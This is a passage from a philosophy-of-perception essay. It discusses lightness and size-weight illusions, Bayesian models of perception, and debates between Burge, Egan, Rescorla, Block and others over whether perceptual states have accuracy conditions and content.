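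Radonjić and Gilchrist, in *Lightness perception in simple images* (2014), tested a scene like this. They painted half of the inside of a dome black (4.6 percent reflectance) and the other half dark grey (8.6 percent). Observers put their heads inside, so that the dome filled their visual field, and memorised the two shades. They then picked the closest matches from a separately lit chart of 16 greys. The experiment used four levels of illumination, the brightest 58 times as bright as the dimmest, with about 20 observers for each.

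The dark grey half looked nearly white at every level. The average matches were between 8.6 and 8.9 on the Munsell scale of greys, where a typical white is 9.5. These values correspond to a reflectance of roughly 70 to 76 percent, so the surface looked eight or nine times as reflective as it was. The rule had predicted a factor of 10.5, which was in the right direction and close to the actual size of the error. The rule is not a complete explanation, though, since a dark region also looks lighter when it is a single surface that fills more than half of the visual field.

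The theory also led to a prediction that failed. When researchers hang a row of five squares, from black to white, in mid-air under a bright spotlight, the black square looks light grey and the row seems to span a much smaller range of greys. If the visual system had only underestimated the spotlight, all the squares should have looked lighter by the same proportion. According to anchoring theory, each square's lightness is an average of two values: a correct one relative to the other squares, and one relative to the dimmer room, where every square counts as white.

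Black paper reflects about a thirtieth as much light as white paper. So once the spotlight is 30 times as strong as the room light, even the black square sends out as much light as white paper in the room would. If the original mechanism were right, making the spotlight stronger should not compress the range any further, but Soranzo and Gilchrist report that it does. They reject that mechanism but keep the idea that the surroundings influence the squares. Lightness researchers thus use errors to test their theories of how people see lightness in general.

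### Why the smaller box feels heavier

In the size-weight illusion, a person lifts two boxes of equal weight and the smaller one feels heavier. People expect larger things to be heavier, and in a simple Bayesian model that expectation should make the larger box feel heavier. Some psychologists have therefore called the illusion "anti-Bayesian".

The illusion persists even after people adapt their lifting force to the true weights, which takes a few lifts. This counts against an old explanation that the large box feels light because people lift it with too much force and it comes up easily.

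Peters, Ma and Shams (2016), in *The Size-Weight Illusion is not anti-Bayesian after all*, argue that simple models leave out density. An object's weight is its volume times its density, so for a small object A and a large object B,

weight of A / weight of B = (volume of A / volume of B) × (density of A / density of B)

In their model, the perceptual system assigns a prior probability of 0.8 to the densities being equal, 0.15 to the smaller object being denser, and 0.05 to the larger object being denser.

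The largest cube in the experiments had 27 times the volume of the smallest. People underestimate differences in volume, so the model uses a ratio of about 10. If the densities are equal, the large cube should weigh about ten times as much as the small one. If the small cube is denser, the model's settings imply that it should weigh about a third more than the large one. Lifting the cubes provides evidence that their weights are about equal, which fits the second hypothesis much better. A rough calculation with these settings raises the probability that the small cube is denser from 0.15 to about 0.9. The final estimate is a compromise between "equal" and "a third more", so the small cube should feel about a quarter heavier.

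In the first experiment, 30 people lifted pairs of equally heavy cubes by identical handles and said how heavy the second felt if the first counted as 10. The illusion grew with the difference in size, as the model predicts. In a second experiment, the researchers told people that the smaller cube was denser and asked them to guess its weight without touching it. When the same people lifted the cubes a day or two later, those who had expected a greater difference in density tended to have a stronger illusion. The correlation was significant for five of the six pairs of sizes.

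The model depends heavily on the assumption that if a smaller object is denser, it is also heavier. Pisu, Graf and Adams (2025), in *The size-weight illusion and beyond*, object that small everyday objects tend to be a little denser than large ones but still lighter. They also tested the model on a wider range of objects by having thirty people lift 105 pairs of cubes that varied in size, weight and density in small steps. When two cubes have nearly equal density, the model favors the hypothesis that their densities are equal, and so predicts that the larger will feel heavier. Instead, the smaller of two equally heavy cubes felt heavier even when they were close in size and therefore in density. The model explained only 41 percent of the variance in the errors.

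Bays (2024), in *Weight illusions explained by efficient coding based on correlated natural statistics*, offers a different Bayesian account, in which the nervous system encodes common combinations of size and weight more precisely than rare ones. This can push estimates away from what is expected. Pisu and colleagues built a similar model, which fitted the errors well but wrongly predicted which judgements would vary most. They conclude that the illusion is probably not Bayesian. Their own formula fits the perceived weights very closely and gives density about three times as much influence when two objects weigh nearly the same. They say they don't know why perception should work like this.

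This limits the argument from systematic error. In the dome, the error follows from a rule that is useful in ordinary rooms. Researchers can also predict the error in the size-weight illusion, but nobody has yet shown convincingly that it follows from a rule for getting weights right. But both sides in the dispute over Bayes assume that the cubes weigh the same and that one feels heavier.

### Whether the mismatch is an error

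An opponent can describe the results of both experiments as mismatches between responses and physical measurements, without mentioning error. People who faced a surface with a reflectance of 8.6 percent chose a chip with a reflectance of over 70 percent, and people who lifted two equal cubes gave them different numbers. But pressing the wrong key by accident also produces a mismatch, and that isn't an illusion.

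The responses must therefore at least show how things looked or felt. In the dome experiment, observers chose their matches from memory, which may have added some error, but forgetting is unlikely to explain why all four groups chose near-whites. The size-weight illusion persists even when lifters know that the weights are equal, so their reports don't just express a belief. The reports also don't simply follow what the hands do, since the lifting forces become correct while the reports remain wrong. The obvious explanation is that people report how heavy the cubes feel, and that this feeling is separate from both their beliefs and their grip.

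We also need a reason to compare the response with reflectance rather than luminance, which is what a light meter pointed at the dome measures. In the dimmest condition, the dark grey half had a luminance of 0.42 candelas per square metre, while a chip like the ones people chose had a luminance of about 250. If observers had been trying to match luminance, they would have been wrong by a factor of about 600 in dim light and about 10 in bright light. The mismatch with reflectance is nearly constant, and the anchoring rule predicts most of it. So reflectance is the right standard for this response, because the response follows reflectance whenever something white is in view.

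A subject's numerical ratings still can't show everything about a percept. Pisu and colleagues told their subjects that a reference cube weighed 50 units. If every cube, including that one, had felt twice as heavy as it should, the subjects would have given the same numbers. Psychologists call this the El Greco problem, after the idea that the painter made his figures too long because his eyesight stretched everything. Such eyesight would have stretched his view of the canvas too, so the figures he painted would have had normal proportions.

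We can therefore be more confident about comparisons. When one cube feels heavier than another of the same weight, the perceptual state is inaccurate, because it is accurate only if the first cube *is* heavier. In the dome experiment, a dark surface looks the same as a chip at least eight times as reflective, so observers misperceive at least one of them. To conclude that they misperceive the dome, we have to assume that they see the chart roughly correctly. Anchoring theory supports this assumption, since the chart includes a real white.

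The opponent can still reply that the dome merely breaks a correlation, and Soranzo and Gilchrist themselves write at one point of "so-called errors". But this reply goes beyond describing a response and a measurement, and it brings back the earlier dispute over whether biological function can replace accuracy.

Brian Rogers, a vision scientist at Oxford, doubts that the concept of illusion is useful, arguing that nobody has a satisfactory way to separate illusory from veridical perceptions. One of his concerns is what he calls facsimiles, such as the Ames room. This distorted room sends a single eye at a peephole the same light as an ordinary rectangular room would. The viewer sees a rectangular room, and no visual system could do better with that light. Other so-called illusions are by-products of mechanisms that serve us well elsewhere.

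Rogers has a point about the category of illusion. If every departure from a measurement is an illusion, then most perception is illusory, because perceptual constancy is rarely perfect. But if only a failure to make good use of the light counts, the Ames room is not an illusion. We can still ask how far a perception is from the truth without classifying it as illusory or not. The Ames room looks rectangular and isn't, even if it is sensible for a visual system to treat it as rectangular. So Rogers's doubts count against using illusions as a special kind of evidence, but they don't show that perception lacks accuracy conditions.

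### Perception that does not aim at physical properties

Someone can deny that perception is accurate without denying that it has accuracy conditions. Similarly, someone who thinks a newspaper prints only lies still thinks its stories contain claims.

The neuroscientist Dale Purves rejects the idea that perception aims to recover physical properties. He thinks underdetermination leaves the visual system with no way to compare its percepts with the surfaces themselves. On his view, behaviour that worked in the past shaped the brain's connections, and what we see reflects how often various patterns of light occurred in that history.

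Suppose that a patch sends 50 units of light to the eye. In past scenes with dark surroundings, 80 percent of patches sent less than that, while in scenes with bright surroundings only 30 percent did. The patch ranks higher against a dark background than against a bright one, so it should look lighter there, and it does. Purves can explain this without estimating the patch's reflectance. He regards the difference between what we see and what instruments measure as a normal result of how vision works. So he denies that percepts have accuracy conditions concerning physical properties, and saying that he thinks all percepts are false would be misleading.

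Ganson and colleagues list Purves's 2011 book with Beau Lotto among the recent alternatives to anchoring theory. This is awkward for Burge, because it means some vision scientists explain illusions without referring to error. Burge can reply that a creature's percepts can be accurate or inaccurate even if the creature can't check them. He can also ask why the past behaviour succeeded. If an animal found ripe fruit because its percepts varied with the colour of the fruit's skin, the skin is part of the explanation of its success. Purves can accept this and say that a useful ranking is enough. His theory would then compete with Burge's interpretation on how well it predicts what people see.

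The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman compares perception to a computer desktop. A file's icon may be blue and rectangular although the file is neither, and the icon is useful because it hides the machine's workings. His interface theory holds that natural selection favours percepts that guide useful action, and that these generally do not resemble reality. He supports this with simulated competitions between creatures. Suppose an animal needs a moderate amount of salt, so that 50 units is best and both 5 and 95 are bad. One creature sees only whether the amount is above or below 50. Another sees amounts near 50 as green and both extremes as red. The second will choose better, although its colours don't follow the order of the amounts.

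Hoffman denies that perception is accurate, at least about objects and their physical properties. This denial seems to require that percepts have accuracy conditions, but his comparison of percepts to desktop icons suggests otherwise. A blue icon isn't a mistake about the file's colour, because the icon's colour isn't meant to show the file's colour. If percepts are like icons in this respect, they aren't false either. Hoffman also proposes to redefine illusions as percepts that fail to guide adaptive behaviour, which replaces accuracy with usefulness, much as Springle does.

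The salt example doesn't decide between these readings. The second creature's green could mean "a moderate amount of salt", and then it would be accurate whenever the amount was moderate. The simulation shows that selection need not favour percepts that preserve the order of physical amounts. It takes a further argument to show that the percepts selection does favour are false or have no accuracy conditions.

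### Illusions without an inaccurate state

Relational views deny that perceptual states have accuracy conditions, but they still treat seeing as a relation to things in the world. Ganson and colleagues point out that this relation is missing in hallucination, which is why relationalists say that normal and hallucinatory states share no perceptual kind. An illusion, however, involves a real object, so a relationalist can treat it as a case of seeing.

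The relationalist then has to explain why the dark grey surface looks white. Charles Travis's approach would locate the mistake in what the observer concludes. This fits poorly with the size-weight illusion, since people who know that the cubes weigh the same still feel a difference. Travis could say that the felt difference is merely misleading, but he would then have to say what it consists in.

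Bill Brewer, another relationalist, gives a more detailed answer. On his account, a thing looks white if, from the viewer's position, it has visually relevant similarities to typical white things. The dark grey half of the dome resembles a white surface in an ordinary room because each has the highest luminance in view. On this account, the observer sees a dark grey surface that looks white because of this real similarity. Nothing in the experience is false, although someone who relied on it would probably form a false belief. Anchoring theory even helps Brewer, because it identifies which similarity matters.

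But the surface also resembles other dark grey surfaces, such as in reflectance. It looks white and not dark grey because of how the visual system processes luminance, so Brewer needs to use the science to determine which similarities are relevant. He can accept this if the processing only determines how the viewer is related to the surface. Burge will answer that the anchoring rule puts the viewer in the same kind of state in front of the dome as in front of white paper, and that psychologists identify this state by the reflectance it attributes. Brewer can agree that the two situations share something and call it a way of looking. He would then have to explain why psychologists measure that way of looking in percentages of reflectance and compare the result with the surface's actual reflectance.

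## Whether content is only a gloss on the mathematics

Frances Egan can agree that psychologists compare the percentage of light a surface appears to reflect with the percentage it actually reflects, but she thinks this comparison is not part of their theory. On her view, a computational theory explains how we see by describing real structures in the brain, the mathematical function they compute, and the features of the environment that make this function useful. The added claim that these structures represent surfaces is an "intentional gloss", an informal description that links the theory to the questions people began with. If she is right, premise 4 of Burge's argument is false, because the explanations don't need accuracy conditions.

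### Mathematical content and cognitive content

In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* and elsewhere, Egan illustrates computation with a device that adds. We map the device's states to numbers. Going into the state mapped to 2 and then the state mapped to 3 causes the device to go into the state mapped to 5, and so on for other sums. The states are vehicles, and Egan is a realist about them. She calls the numbers their mathematical content. Content about things in the environment, such as edges or distances, is cognitive content, and only this belongs to the gloss.

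Egan reads Marr's filter in the same way. She holds that the function it computes, the Laplacian of a Gaussian, makes it the device it is. It would compute the same function in a world where light behaved differently, or in an auditory system, where it would smooth a signal from the ears. Her other main example is a theory of reaching by Shadmehr and Wise, in which the brain subtracts the hand's position from the target's. If the hand is 10 cm to the right of the body and 20 cm in front of it, and a cup is 30 cm to the right and 40 cm in front, the hand has to move 20 cm to the right and 20 cm forward. A mariner who knows where his ship and a buried treasure lie relative to his home port can work out his course by the same subtraction.

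The function alone doesn't explain why computing it helps anyone to see. Egan therefore adds an "ecological component", a set of general facts about the creature's normal environment, including Marr's constraints, such as continuity. So Egan's version of the theory includes distal things and how internal states correlate with them. It leaves out only the claim that the states represent them.

Theorists still have good reasons to assign content to a state. Doing so connects the mathematics with seeing, helps students follow each stage of processing, and can stand in for details not yet discovered. But which content they choose depends on their purposes. The state that makes a frog snap correlates with flies, with food and with small dark moving things. Someone studying the frog's ecology may say that the state represents a fly, while someone studying how the frog's vision works may prefer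 "small dark moving thing". Philosophers have looked for a natural relation, such as a causal or evolutionary one, that selects one of these contents, but they haven't agreed on any. Researchers assign contents anyway, and Egan concludes that their explanatory interests determine which ones they choose.

In *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, a review of Egan's 2025 book, Orlandi (2026) objects that our inability to specify exactly what the state represents doesn't show that it represents nothing, or that its content depends on our interests. Some contents are much more plausible than others because of how the animal works and where it lives. Egan accepts part of this. She says that we could interpret a system's states as stock prices only if they tracked the market. They disagree about whether the remaining choice, between "fly" and "small dark moving thing", makes all content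 a gloss.

### The same device on another planet

Egan also argues that a vehicle could have had different content. She imagines a device called Visua, which computes depth from the disparity between two images. Its states correlate with the edges of objects, and a theorist describes them as representing edges. On another planet, where light behaves differently, the states of a physically identical device correlate with shadows, and tracking shadows helps the creatures there to see.

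The theorist has written a successful textbook, and the publisher wants an edition that will sell on both planets. So the theorist writes that the device represents "edgedows", a category that covers edges and shadows, like Segal's "crackdow". Readers on Earth now need an appendix to learn how their own eyes detect edges, and sales there collapse. The computational theory is the same in both editions, since both devices compute the same function by the same algorithm with the same wiring. According to Egan, the only reason to prefer one content over another is the convenience of readers.

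Orlandi replies that Egan begs the question when she says that the *same kind* of state could have had another content. The visual and auditory filters may compute the same function, but the two sides disagree about whether their states are of the same kind. An aneroid barometer can serve as an altimeter, and the kind of instrument it is then depends partly on what it measures. This seems right, since a repairer would treat the two as the same mechanism but a pilot wouldn't. The transplanted device shows that we *can* classify states without regard to content. To show that vision science needs no other classification, Egan has to rely on her claim that the function, the vehicles and the ecological facts already explain everything.

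Egan still allows for error. In dim light, a shadow may produce the state that edges normally produce. The device is computing its usual function, but the visual system has failed to detect what is where. If a theorist has assigned the content "edge" to the state, the state misrepresents the shadow as an edge. Egan writes in her *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* that mental states have accuracy conditions "only relative to a pragmatically motivated gloss". The gloss lets us sort the runs of a causal process into accurate ones and mistakes. This requires correlations and an interpretation, but no special representing relation between the state and edges. In a comment on the blog's *Symposium* about the book, she adds that causal relations between Paris and a brain state may be a reason to interpret the state as representing Paris, but that the interpretation isn't itself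 a relation between the brain and Paris.

### Which function a device computes

In *Troubles with mathematical contents*, Facchin argues that mathematical content is no more determinate than cognitive content. This matters if cognitive content is a gloss because nothing in nature settles it, since the same reason would then apply to mathematical content. For example, the states of a device that adds two numbers from 1 to 9 correspond equally well to presidents of the United States, in order of office. When it adds 7 and 9 to get 16, we could also say that it takes Jackson and Harrison and returns Lincoln. Facchin also doubts that Egan can explain in natural terms why the states have their mathematical contents, and Egan herself thinks such an explanation is unlikely.

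Shagrir's *On Egan's Conception of Computation* gives a less fanciful example, an electrical component whose output voltage is low only if both its inputs are low.

| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high counts as 1 | If low counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |
| high, low | high | 1, 0 gives 1 | 0, 1 gives 0 |
| low, high | high | 0, 1 gives 1 | 1, 0 gives 0 |
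| low, low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |

The component computes OR if high voltage counts as 1, and AND if low voltage does. Shagrir connects it to a robot arm with two pressure sensors. In one arrangement, pressure produces a high voltage, and the arm moves when either sensor is pressed. In the other, pressure produces a low voltage, and the arm moves only when both are pressed. We would explain the arm's behaviour by OR in the first arrangement and by AND in the second, although the component is the same. Shagrir suggests that what the voltages represent, namely pressure, determines which function the component computes. If so, Egan can't identify the function first and add the content afterwards.

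Egan's *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* answers that the difference between the arms is causal. Once we know how the component responds to each voltage and what the voltages do, we can explain the movement without any facts about representation. She is right that the wiring explains why each arm moves. But we could describe the same wiring without writing 1 for pressure. We write 1 for pressure because we want to know what pressing the sensors does. The choice between OR and AND therefore depends partly on our interests, as does the choice between "fly" and "small dark moving thing".

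Egan seems willing to accept this result. In 2014 she wrote that internal structures have their mathematical contents essentially. In the precis, she says there is little point in asking whether they *really* represent particular vectors, and that all attributions of content have a pragmatic rationale. The mathematics serves to describe how the device's states cause one another. According to Shagrir, she dismisses readings like Facchin's presidents because they don't help explain the capacity in question.

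Orlandi reports that Egan's book compares mathematical content to measurement. The Celsius scale shares a structure with temperature, but an object at 20 °C doesn't contain the number 20. Orlandi therefore wonders whether mathematical content is content at all. If the comparison is right, it probably isn't, and Egan's theory then involves no content of any sort, only causes that we describe with numbers. This brings her closer to Chomsky than her talk of two kinds of content suggests. It also means she can't say mathematical content is more real than cognitive content, though it doesn't make her position inconsistent.

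### Metres and feet

Rescorla has three objections to Egan's account as a reading of Bayesian models. The first is that the models posit internal states. Egan denies this and reads the models as specifying only which output goes with which input. But the models place a prior, a likelihood and a posterior between the stimulus and the estimate, and models of movement often include a long sequence of such states. Egan could concede the point with little change to her view, because her general account already includes algorithms and internal structures. She could count a prior among the real vehicles and treat only its content as a gloss.

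Rescorla's other objections rest on his claim that we can identify which estimate a model produces, and which prior it contains, only by the sizes or speeds they represent. Without that content, he argues, we can't use the prior to explain anything. He complains that Egan never shows, for even one model, how to identify estimates and priors without it.

He thinks that the mathematics can't do this because it depends on our units. Suppose that a walker's navigation system has a prior over velocities along a line, centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1 metre per second. There are about 3.28 feet in a metre, so in feet per second the standard deviation is 3.28. If *p* is the density in metres per second and *k* is 3.28, the density in feet per second is

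*q*(*y*) = *p*(*y*/*k*) / *k*

Suppose a curve describes a walker's prior over velocities in metres per second. Redrawing it in feet per second makes it 3.28 times wider and lowers its peak from about 0.40 to about 0.12. But both curves give a probability of 0.34 to velocities between 0 and 1 metre per second, or 3.28 feet per second, so they describe the same prior. Since the walker presumably uses neither unit, Rescorla treats the curves as mere tools for describing that prior.

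Egan finds this argument puzzling and compares it to arguing that an adding machine can't really add because we write sums in base 10. The comparison fails, as Rescorla's answer implies. Seven is the same number in decimal and in binary, but a speed of 1 metre per second gets a different number when we switch to feet. The function can change as well. If a prior falls off exponentially with speed, the most probable speed is the measured one minus a constant. With suitable settings, the constant is 1 in metres per second and 3.28 in feet per second, so the function changes from "subtract 1" to "subtract 3.28".

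However, both functions describe a system that subtracts the same speed. Egan's comparison with measurement suggests the better reply that only the structure common to all choices of unit is real. Some functions don't even change with the unit. In the earlier example of the low-contrast pattern, the visual system halved its measurement, and halving a speed is the same operation in any unit. So the argument from units shows that the particular numbers are conventional, but it doesn't show that content must take their place.

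Structure alone still doesn't distinguish a prior over speeds from a prior over sizes. To do that, Egan would have to use the ecological component. She could say that an estimate concerns speed because it normally correlates with speed. The prior itself doesn't vary with the speed of the thing in view, but she could identify it as a prior over speeds by its effect on estimates that do.

### Explaining the slow pattern without content

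We can test whether Egan could accept Rescorla's description of the models but deny that content explains anything by considering the pattern that moves at 10 degrees per second and looks as if it moves at 5. At low contrast the signal is noisy, and the system responds to noise by halving its measurement, so it goes into the visual state that normally occurs when something moves at 5 degrees per second ("state F"). This policy is useful if most things move slowly. The explanation mentions vehicles, a function, correlations and an environment, all of which Egan allows, and it predicts the same responses as the Bayesian model.

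Rescorla could reply that "state F" is only another name for an estimate of 5 degrees per second. The word "normally" gives him some support, because state F goes with a speed of about 5 in high contrast but may go with a speed of 10 in fog. We treat high contrast as the normal condition, and the natural reason is that people see speeds more or less *correctly* there. If so, the explanation relies on accuracy after all. Egan can answer that the theorist's task determines which conditions are normal. The theorist set out to explain how people manage to see speeds, so the conditions in which they manage it count as normal.

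Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, uses Chang and Tsao's (2017) study of face recognition in macaques to try to show that content belongs in the theory. He accepts Egan's conditions for this. Researchers must use content to say which state is which, and something other than their convenience must determine what the content is.

Chang and Tsao marked landmarks by hand on 200 photographs of faces and derived 25 numbers for each face's shape, such as the width of the face and the height of the eyes, and another 25 for the rest of its appearance, such as skin texture and colour. They found that each cell responds to a face by computing a dot product, which means multiplying each of the face's 50 numbers by a fixed weight specific to that cell and adding the results.

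A face described by two numbers for shape and two for appearance might be written (2, 1, 3, −1). A cell with numbers (1, 2, 0, 0) gives 2 + 2 = 4 and ignores appearance. A cell with numbers (0, 0, 1, 2) gives 3 − 2 = 1 and ignores shape. Heemskerk argues that both cells compute the same function, the dot product, and that Chang and Tsao tell them apart by content. Location doesn't distinguish them, because each of the two brain areas contains some cells of both kinds.

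Egan has an easy answer to this part of the argument. Multiplying by (1, 2, 0, 0) and multiplying by (0, 0, 1, 2) are different functions, even though both are dot products. Heemskerk anticipates this answer and says that no mathematical principle determines a cell's numbers, and that researchers find them by observing what the cell responds to. But discovering a function by observation doesn't make it any less mathematical. The mathematics doesn't specify which numbers describe shape, but Egan can put this in the ecological component.

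Heemskerk's second argument is better. Neuroscientists often study what *they* can decode from brain activity, which may be more than the brain can use. In a study he cites by Grootswagers and colleagues, only some of the decodable information was related to what the subjects did. He proposes that a state's content should include only what later stages of the same brain can decode. Flies may make a toad's snap more likely to succeed, but if the toad's brain can recover only the presence of small black dots, the toad's state doesn't represent flies. This limit depends on the toad's brain rather than the theorist's purposes, so less of the content depends on Egan's pragmatic considerations.

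The evidence for the limit in the face study is still incomplete. Chang and Tsao reconstructed faces with great accuracy from the activity of about 200 cells and proposed that the brain might read the cells in a similar way, but Heemskerk acknowledges that this needs further testing. Even if the proposal is true, it would show only which information the brain uses. Burge would require more for representation, since a system can use information without being in a state that is accurate or inaccurate.

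Heemskerk also imagines that all faces become flat, each face emits its own sound, and the cells now respond to the sounds. The animal would then either be unable to recognise faces or recognise them by a different method, so he concludes that a change of content makes a difference to the system. But the causes of the cells' activity also change, and Egan can attribute the difference to the change in causes.

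### Discovering vehicles

Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, think that Egan can't separate the vehicles from the gloss, because researchers need content to find the vehicles. To pick out one of the brain's many signals, an experimenter looks for activity that correlates with something like the appearance of a cue, and takes the activity to represent it. Further results may then lead the experimenter to revise both the content and the vehicle. The vehicle might change from the firing of single cells to a pattern across many cells, or from how often cells fire to when they fire. Mace and Roskies find it arbitrary to leave content out of the theory when content is so central to constructing it.

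In her *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan says that a cue or a feature of a stimulus is one of the objective facts that help to determine content, not content itself, and that its causal relation to the vehicle belongs to the theory. She allows that a provisional content can guide the search but denies that this makes it part of what the search discovers. This is a good reply as far as explanation is concerned. Kekulé is supposed to have thought of the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail, but chemists don't need the snake to explain how benzene behaves. Mace and Roskies themselves allow that a finished theory might do without content, though they think an account of the science should cover how researchers work as well as what they end up with.

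### Accuracy in what the theory explains

Content may still be part of what researchers want to explain. One reader of Egan's precis objected that theorists begin with a capacity, such as seeing where things are, that they already describe in terms of content, so content can't be optional. Egan agreed that this description is intentional but replied that it doesn't follow that the explanation is too.

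Egan's reply is correct, but anyone who claims to explain why people see the low-contrast pattern's speed wrongly has to accept that they see it wrongly. Similarly, an engineer could explain every move of a chess computer by its circuits, without mentioning chess. But if the engineer claims to have explained why the computer lost, she has to accept that it lost. Egan could answer that accuracy is real only relative to a gloss, just as losing at chess is real only relative to rules people have adopted.

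She extends her view to experience. According to Orlandi, she holds that seeing something red is having the kind of experience that typically occurs when one faces something red. On this account, the observers inside Radonjić and Gilchrist's dome had the kind of experience that white surfaces typically cause, but a dark grey surface caused it. We can describe the illusion this way without calling anything inaccurate. But as Orlandi points out, the account doesn't explain what such an experience is, and both relationalists and those who think that experiences represent could accept it.

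The dome experiment also leaves a choice of content open. If looking white meant only "has the highest luminance here", the observers would have made no mistake about the dark grey half. Psychologists take the task of lightness perception to be telling surfaces apart by reflectance, so they say that the dark grey half looked like a surface of much higher reflectance. Egan has to say that this task comes from the psychologists' question.

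The task more plausibly belongs to the perceiver. People and animals use lightness to recognise a surface when the lighting changes, and they would do so even if nobody had ever studied vision. Luminance rank would often be a poor guide for this, because a grey card has the highest luminance beside a black card but loses that rank when a white card is added. Egan herself says that a structure has its cognitive content only because of how the creature uses it. If that use favours reflectance over luminance rank, the standard by which the observers in the dome were wrong doesn't depend on anyone's explanatory interests.

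## Whether perceivers compute with probabilities or only behave as if they did

The observers in the dome may have misperceived the dark grey half by a standard that nobody invented for them, but this doesn't show that their visual systems used probabilities, since anchoring theory explains the error with a ratio and a rule. Bayesian models involve two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that perception ends in an estimate that can be accurate or inaccurate. The second is that the perceiver arrives at this estimate through credal states, such as a prior and a posterior.

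Realists about Bayesian models think that when a model explains people's responses well, something like its priors and posteriors probably exists in the perceiver and causes the estimate. Instrumentalists think the model only predicts which estimate goes with which stimulus. Rescorla is a realist, but one can accept that such states exist without accepting that they cause the estimate.

### Percepts without probabilities

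Block (2018), in *If perception is probabilistic, why doesn't it seem probabilistic?*, accepts that perception represents the scene but doubts that it assigns probabilities to anything. Cells in the visual cortex that respond most strongly to a vertical grid also respond, more weakly, to grids tilted by up to 30 degrees either way. If the strength of a response stood for a probability, the visual system would assign some probability to a range of tilts whenever we looked at a vertical grid. Yet in good light the grid doesn't look even slightly tilted.

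Block accepts that this alone doesn't rule out probabilities, since they could be unconscious. Some psychologists suggest that the visual system has an unconscious distribution and that we are conscious only of samples from it. Vul and colleagues flashed 26 letters, each for a fiftieth of a second, and asked people for several guesses about which letter had been circled. They took the guesses to be samples from one distribution. Block replies that these people were only guessing, so we can learn little about ordinary seeing from the experiment. If we normally saw many samples, the grid should look tilted in several ways at once, and if we saw one random sample, it should often look tilted when it isn't.

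This last point depends on how wide the distribution is. One cell gives only vague information about tilt, but thousands together might leave almost no probability for tilts of more than a degree, and then a random sample would nearly always look vertical. Block agrees that the information is spread over many cells, but he thinks they could settle on one orientation by competing, without any state that assigns probabilities. He therefore treats the likelihoods in Bayesian models as "as if" constructs. Gross argues that defenders of probabilities can meet Block's challenge whether they put the probability in a state's content or in the system's attitude. So we probably can't tell from how things look whether perceivers compute with probabilities.

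If Block is right, perceivers have no prior, so Rescorla can no longer argue that we need represented speeds to say which prior a perceiver has. But people still see the narrow, low-contrast rhombus moving in the wrong direction, so the estimate still has an accuracy condition. Bayesian models would then support Burge as anchoring theory does, by explaining errors, and the probabilities would add nothing to his case.

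### Good predictions and hidden processes

Ernst and Banks worked out how people would judge a ridge's height if they combined sight and touch as precisely as possible, and found that people came close to this. Colombo and Seriès, in *Bayes in the Brain*, object that this only compares people's performance with a benchmark and doesn't show how they achieve it. They cite Maloney and Mamassian, who showed that an observer with a look-up table, learned through rewards, could do equally well without using Bayes' rule.

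Modellers also tend to choose priors and losses for convenience. Many assume that the loss grows with the square of the error, because the best estimate is then the mean of the posterior. Colombo and Seriès report that when Körding and Wolpert measured the loss people seemed to assign to errors in a movement task, it grew roughly with the square for small errors but more slowly for large ones. A realist can call the convenient assumption an approximation, but will find it harder to answer critics who think that modellers adjust the prior until the model fits. *The myth of the Bayesian brain* raises a similar worry, that the whole approach has become flexible enough to explain anything. This is less of a problem for the rhombus model, which could have failed its test.

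Maloney and Mamassian propose a test that could distinguish a Bayesian observer from one that uses a look-up table. People learn two tasks, each with its own prior and amount of noise, and are then tested on a new combination of prior and noise. In the formula for estimating speed, the measurement's weight is σₚ²/(σₚ² + σ²). The table shows the best weights if people train on two of the four combinations.

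| | Noise of 2.5 | Noise of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Prior with a standard deviation of 10 | 0.94 (trained) | 0.50 (new) |
| Prior with a standard deviation of 5 | 0.80 (new) | 0.20 (trained) |

Someone who has stored the priors and the noise levels separately can work out the new weights at once, while someone who has only learned to use 0.94 in one task and 0.20 in the other has to learn them from scratch. Colombo and Seriès would count success without much practice as evidence for realism, but they say researchers rarely run such tests. Failure would be harder to interpret, because a person may have different priors for different tasks.

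Colombo, Elkin and Hartmann (2018), in *Being Realist about Bayes, and the Predictive Processing Theory of Mind*, reject the more general argument that the Bayesian approach must be the best way to explain what perceivers do because perceivers constantly face uncertainty. There are other ways to handle uncertainty, such as letting a degree of belief be a range, like 0.7 to 0.9, instead of a single number. Colombo and colleagues argue that the Bayesian approach isn't simpler, more unifying or more rational than its rivals, and that the evidence doesn't clearly favour it. They suspect that it is popular partly because statistics and machine learning supply so many tools for it. They therefore recommend staying agnostic about priors and posteriors.

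Rescorla's demand for a rival model applies here too, since a general framework for uncertainty isn't yet a model of anything. Replacing single probabilities with ranges would leave the hypotheses about the scene unchanged, because a belief with a strength of 0.7 to 0.9 must still be a belief *in something*, such as the hypothesis that a sheet of paper is white. Colombo and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that disputes about representation in Bayesian models are pointless if realism fails.

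### Pea plants with divided roots

Block's most vivid argument for instrumentalism concerns plants, and appears in a later book that Rescorla quotes. *Pea Plants Show Risk Sensitivity* (Dener, Kacelnik and Shemesh, 2016) tested a theory that biologists had developed for animals. The theory predicts that an organism will prefer a variable food source when the steady source is poor, and the steady source when it is rich.

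The researchers divided each plant's roots between two pots. The University of Oxford reports that in a preliminary experiment, plants grew more roots in the pot with more nutrients. In the main experiments, both pots had the same average nutrient level, but the level was constant in one and varied in the other. After three months, according to The Scientist's *Evidence of Risk Assessment in Plants Reported*, the researchers weighed the roots in each pot. The plants grew more roots in the variable pot when the average was low, and more in the constant pot when it was high.

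According to expected utility theory, this pattern is best if extra nutrients help little at first, then a lot, then little again. Suppose that 0, 2, 4, 8 and 12 units bring benefits of 0, 1, 6, 10 and 11. At an average of 2 units, the constant pot brings a benefit of 1, while a pot alternating between 0 and 4 brings 3 on average. At an average of 8 units, the constant pot brings 10, while one alternating between 4 and 12 brings 8.5.

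But a plant could follow the recommendation without calculating anything. If we read the same benefits as the amount of root that grows at each nutrient level, the variable pot ends up with more roots in the first case and fewer in the second. The researchers themselves suggest that non-linear effects of nitrogen may explain some of their results.

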